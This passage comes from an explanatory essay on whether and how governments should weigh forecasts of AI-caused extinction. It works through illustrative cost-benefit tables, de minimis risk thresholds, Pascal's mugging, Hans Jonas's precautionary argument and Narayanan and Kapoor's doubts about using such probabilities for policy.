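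For a measure against extinction by AI, the benefit is:

benefit = probability × share of the risk removed × 8 billion × £1.65 million

The table applies this to four measures with invented costs and effects. The last column gives the probability of extinction at which each measure's expected benefit would equal its cost.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit at 0.38% | Benefit at 3% | Pays above |
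|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of new models | £10 billion | 1% | £0.5 trillion | £4 trillion | 0.008% |
| Ten-year halt to advanced AI | £20 trillion | 10% | £5 trillion | £40 trillion | 1.5% |
| Permanent ban | £500 trillion | 90% | £45 trillion | £356 trillion | 4.2% |
| Warning labels on chatbots | £1 billion | 0% | £0 | £0 | Never |

Testing is worth its cost whether the superforecasters or the experts are right, while the ban and the labels are not worth theirs in either case. Only the result for the halt depends on which group is right. If the government accepted costs of up to ten times the benefit, however, the halt would pass at 0.38% as well.

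The money figures are useful only for comparison, because nobody could pay the total. At £1.65 million each, eight billion lives come to more than a hundred times the world's annual output.

A mistake about a measure's effect can matter more than the eightfold difference between the forecasts. If the halt removed only 0.5% of the risk, its benefit under the 3% forecast would fall to £2 trillion, and it would not be justified under either forecast. If it increased the risk, perhaps because less careful developers ignored it and took the lead, a higher probability of extinction would strengthen the case against it. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

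A measure's effects are also hard to estimate because nobody knows what would happen without it. A reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares AI with an asteroid, whose path we can calculate assuming nobody tries to divert it. AI has no such baseline because companies already work on making their systems controllable, since customers want products that do what they ask.

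When the Delphi experts assumed pragmatic safeguards, the number of AI risks they gave more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 fell from 18 to five. Saeri and colleagues cite an international standard, ISO 31000, which advises organisations to put effort into risks in proportion to expected harm. Taken literally, this would send the most money to the largest risk even if nobody knew how to reduce it. The British government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* has a better rule, which is to act on evidence of what is most cost-effective. The Bureau of Reclamation says it would reject rebuilding an entire spillway to cut a dam's yearly chance of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million, which would halve the risk but achieve almost nothing.

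### Ignoring small risks

Since nobody can analyse every danger, many regulators ignore those whose probability is below a chosen threshold, a practice called *de minimis* risk management. Ebert and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration may have been the first to adopt it explicitly, in the 1960s. According to Hansson, the most commonly proposed thresholds are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and few people suggest anything above 1 in 10,000.

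The flaw in ignoring small risks is that they add up. Suppose a regulator ignores every risk below one in a million a year, and a town faces 200 hazards that each give a resident a yearly 0.9 in a million chance of dying. The regulator would ignore them all, but her combined risk would be about 1 in 5,600 a year, well above HSE's limit for the public. A sceptic could dismiss the superforecasters' 1 in 20,000 in the same way, by dividing it into a hundred routes to extinction at 1 in 2 million each.

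The obvious remedy is to add the risks together before applying the threshold. The Bureau of Reclamation adds up the risks from all the ways a single dam could fail, but not the risks from different dams, so a city below two of them could face nearly twice the limit. If each of its 360 dams and dikes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per year, the chance of at least one failure within twenty years would be about even.

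Adding risks together doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which ones to include. A threshold also takes no account of severity. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it isn't loaded, but he would refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. He thinks this is reasonable, because people have to treat many small possibilities as zero to get through the day but should stop doing so when a mistake would be terrible. The Bureau similarly gives extra scrutiny to any dam whose failure could kill an extremely large number of people, even if its chance of failing is below one in a million.

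### Pascal's mugging

Taking every small probability seriously leads to the opposite problem. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed man asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises something enormous in return. Suppose the man claims to have magic powers and offers to save 10¹⁸ lives. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵. The expected gain is 1,000 lives, so he should apparently hand over the wallet. If Pascal lowers his estimate of the probability, the mugger can offset this by promising to save more lives.

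Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning behind some people's belief that AI should be society's top priority. These people count everyone who might ever be born, including simulated people, among the losses from extinction. If extinction would lose 10¹⁵ lives, an action that lowers its chance by one in a trillion is worth 1,000 lives, and little else a person could do would compare. Narayanan and Kapoor liken this to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational, because the loss from unbelief would be infinite.

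The tournament's forecasts don't depend on this reasoning, because a chance of 0.38% is about 1 in 260 and the 30 million expected deaths are all among people now living. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of people would have drastic implications for policy, but they dispute the 1%. However, the mugger's problem can return when someone asks what a single donation or vote would achieve. An action that lowers the risk by one in a trillion saves 0.008 expected lives among people now living, so almost all of its supposed value comes from future generations.

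Another reply is that paying the mugger is no more likely to make him save all those lives than to make him end as many. As with the pencil that might destroy the world, the two possibilities cancel out unless there is evidence that one is more likely. Someone who proposes a measure against AI risk therefore needs evidence that it is more likely to help than to do harm.

Hansson doubts that expected loss has to decide such cases. If compulsory seat belts would reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, requiring them will almost certainly save lives, because luck evens out over many accidents. He contrasts this with a choice between a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people and a 10% chance of killing one. The first option has the lower expected loss, 0.05 deaths against 0.1, but only one accident is at stake, so luck cannot even out. He sees no compelling reason to choose the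 lower figure in such a case taken alone. Applying one rule to many decisions restores the averaging, but the outcomes of other decisions cannot offset a nuclear war.

Giving up expected loss as the test doesn't automatically help the sceptic. It allows Pascal to refuse the mugger, but it also allows a government to spend more on preventing extinction than the expected loss would justify. HSE believes that society rejects some hazards because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are.

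### Jonas and the victims of precaution

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that when people can't tell whether a powerful technology will bring great benefits or disaster, they should give more weight to the prediction of disaster. He reasoned that evolution can survive its mistakes because it works in small steps, while modern technology takes large ones. He also argued that a technology gathers momentum, so people are freer to refuse the first step than later ones. He thought it unjust to mock alarmists afterwards if the disaster didn't happen.

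His main reason was that nobody has the moral right to gamble with the existence of humanity, though people may gamble with what belongs to them. Jonas would allow a desperate risk to avert a supreme evil, but not to make life better, because humanity can live without the improvement. On this view, if the purpose of building superintelligence is to make people richer, it hardly matters whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%.

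HSE's practice gives some support to early caution. It advises against most new housing near chemical plants if a resident's yearly risk would exceed 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses is much cheaper than altering an existing plant and existing homes.

The main objection is that precaution can also harm people. Each person in Britain has roughly a one in a million chance of being killed by electricity each year, but electricity saves many more lives by powering things like heating and life-support machines. HSE also warns that rules written for the worst case can overestimate risks, alarm the public and cost far more than their benefits are worth.

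Suppose the ten-year halt would delay medical discoveries that could save 500,000 people a year, so that five million people would die who could have been saved. If the halt also removed a tenth of the risk of extinction, it would save three million expected lives at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and 24 million at 3%. On the superforecasters' estimate, then, the halt would do more harm than good. Jonas could answer that humanity recovers from the loss of five million people but not from extinction. That answer is strong if the halt prevents extinction, and weaker if it only makes extinction slightly less likely.

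Who bears the harm also matters. Hansson describes a gas leak in a factory. A repairman could stop it, but would have a 90% chance of dying. Letting the gas out would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, or ten expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational person may still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair to him. The patients who died waiting for a medicine could similarly complain that the halt was unfair to them.

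Another difficulty is that people may predict catastrophe from either choice. Sunstein, the legal scholar who wrote about probability neglect, has long objected that strict precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. Halting AI development might lead to a catastrophe if an AI that was never built could have stopped a plague. Jonas's rule works best when only one of the choices threatens humanity, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about whether only one does.

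### Whether governments should use these probabilities

All these calculations need a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has one good enough for public policy. Part of their argument is that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. "Experts said 3%" is not a sufficient reason to stop a company from publishing its models. The experts would have to explain the 3%, and Narayanan and Kapoor find neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory to support it. They also point to the spread of forecasts in the tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures barely above zero.

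The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the few deaths AI has caused so far are evidence about today's technology, not about the future systems people worry about.

Track records can't settle the matter either, because a forecaster can greatly exaggerate rare dangers without noticeably worsening her score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that she reports anything less likely than 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million event. With the squared penalty described earlier, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better. With the logarithmic score, another common rule, it would take about a hundred million.

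They add that officials may not know what to do with the numbers. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. As head of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. A government that accepts the invented costs and effects in the earlier table, but rejects the ten-year halt as too costly, is acting as if the chance of extinction were below 1.5%. If it approves the halt, it is acting as if the chance were higher. It makes this judgement even if it refuses to name a figure, and the refusal makes the judgement harder to criticise. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus and so has an interest in the question, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities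 for such events can be useful for policy. One advantage mentioned in the discussion of that piece is accountability, since a record of forecasts shows who consistently predicts AI progress well. That helps with forecasts about the next few years, but much less with forecasts of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so a government can reject the halt because nobody has justified it. They are right that we can't infer a government's probability from its decision, which also depends on what good and harm it thinks the halt would do. But as a commenter on their essay pointed out, if the probabilities are too uncertain to support restrictions, it is also hard to be confident, without separate evidence, that restrictions are unnecessary and would increase the risk.

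### Measures that pay off across a wide range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. The independent testing in the table nearly qualifies, because it is worth its cost at any probability above 0.008%, but it would waste money if the risk were zero. Better security for hospital computers could qualify fully. If it cost £2 billion and prevented £3 billion of damage from ordinary criminals, it would be worth buying even if AI posed no threat. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

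People who disagree about the risk of extinction can support such measures together, and governments should probably start with them, but they may not be enough. If they cut the experts' 3% risk by a twentieth, the remaining risk would still be about 1 in 2,700 a year, nearly four times HSE's limit for the public. A government that believed the experts would have to consider more expensive measures, and the case for those depends on which forecast is used.

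Under Bureau of Reclamation procedure, engineers who have little confidence in a dam's risk estimate first try to improve the estimate. When they are confident in it and the risk is high, they concentrate on reducing the risk. In the meantime they can watch the dam more closely, store emergency materials beside it or lower the water level, even if nobody can calculate how much safer this makes the dam. For AI, similar steps might include more frequent testing and temporary limits on which outside systems an agent can reach. A government can lift such limits if the danger proves smaller than it feared.

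A government can also decide in advance which findings would justify a costlier measure. The sceptics who debated AI risk in 2023 had named a test result that would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If all of that risk were extinction, the new estimate would still not justify the £20 trillion halt, which is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1.5%. But it would justify an equally effective halt costing £10 trillion, for which the threshold is about 0.8%.
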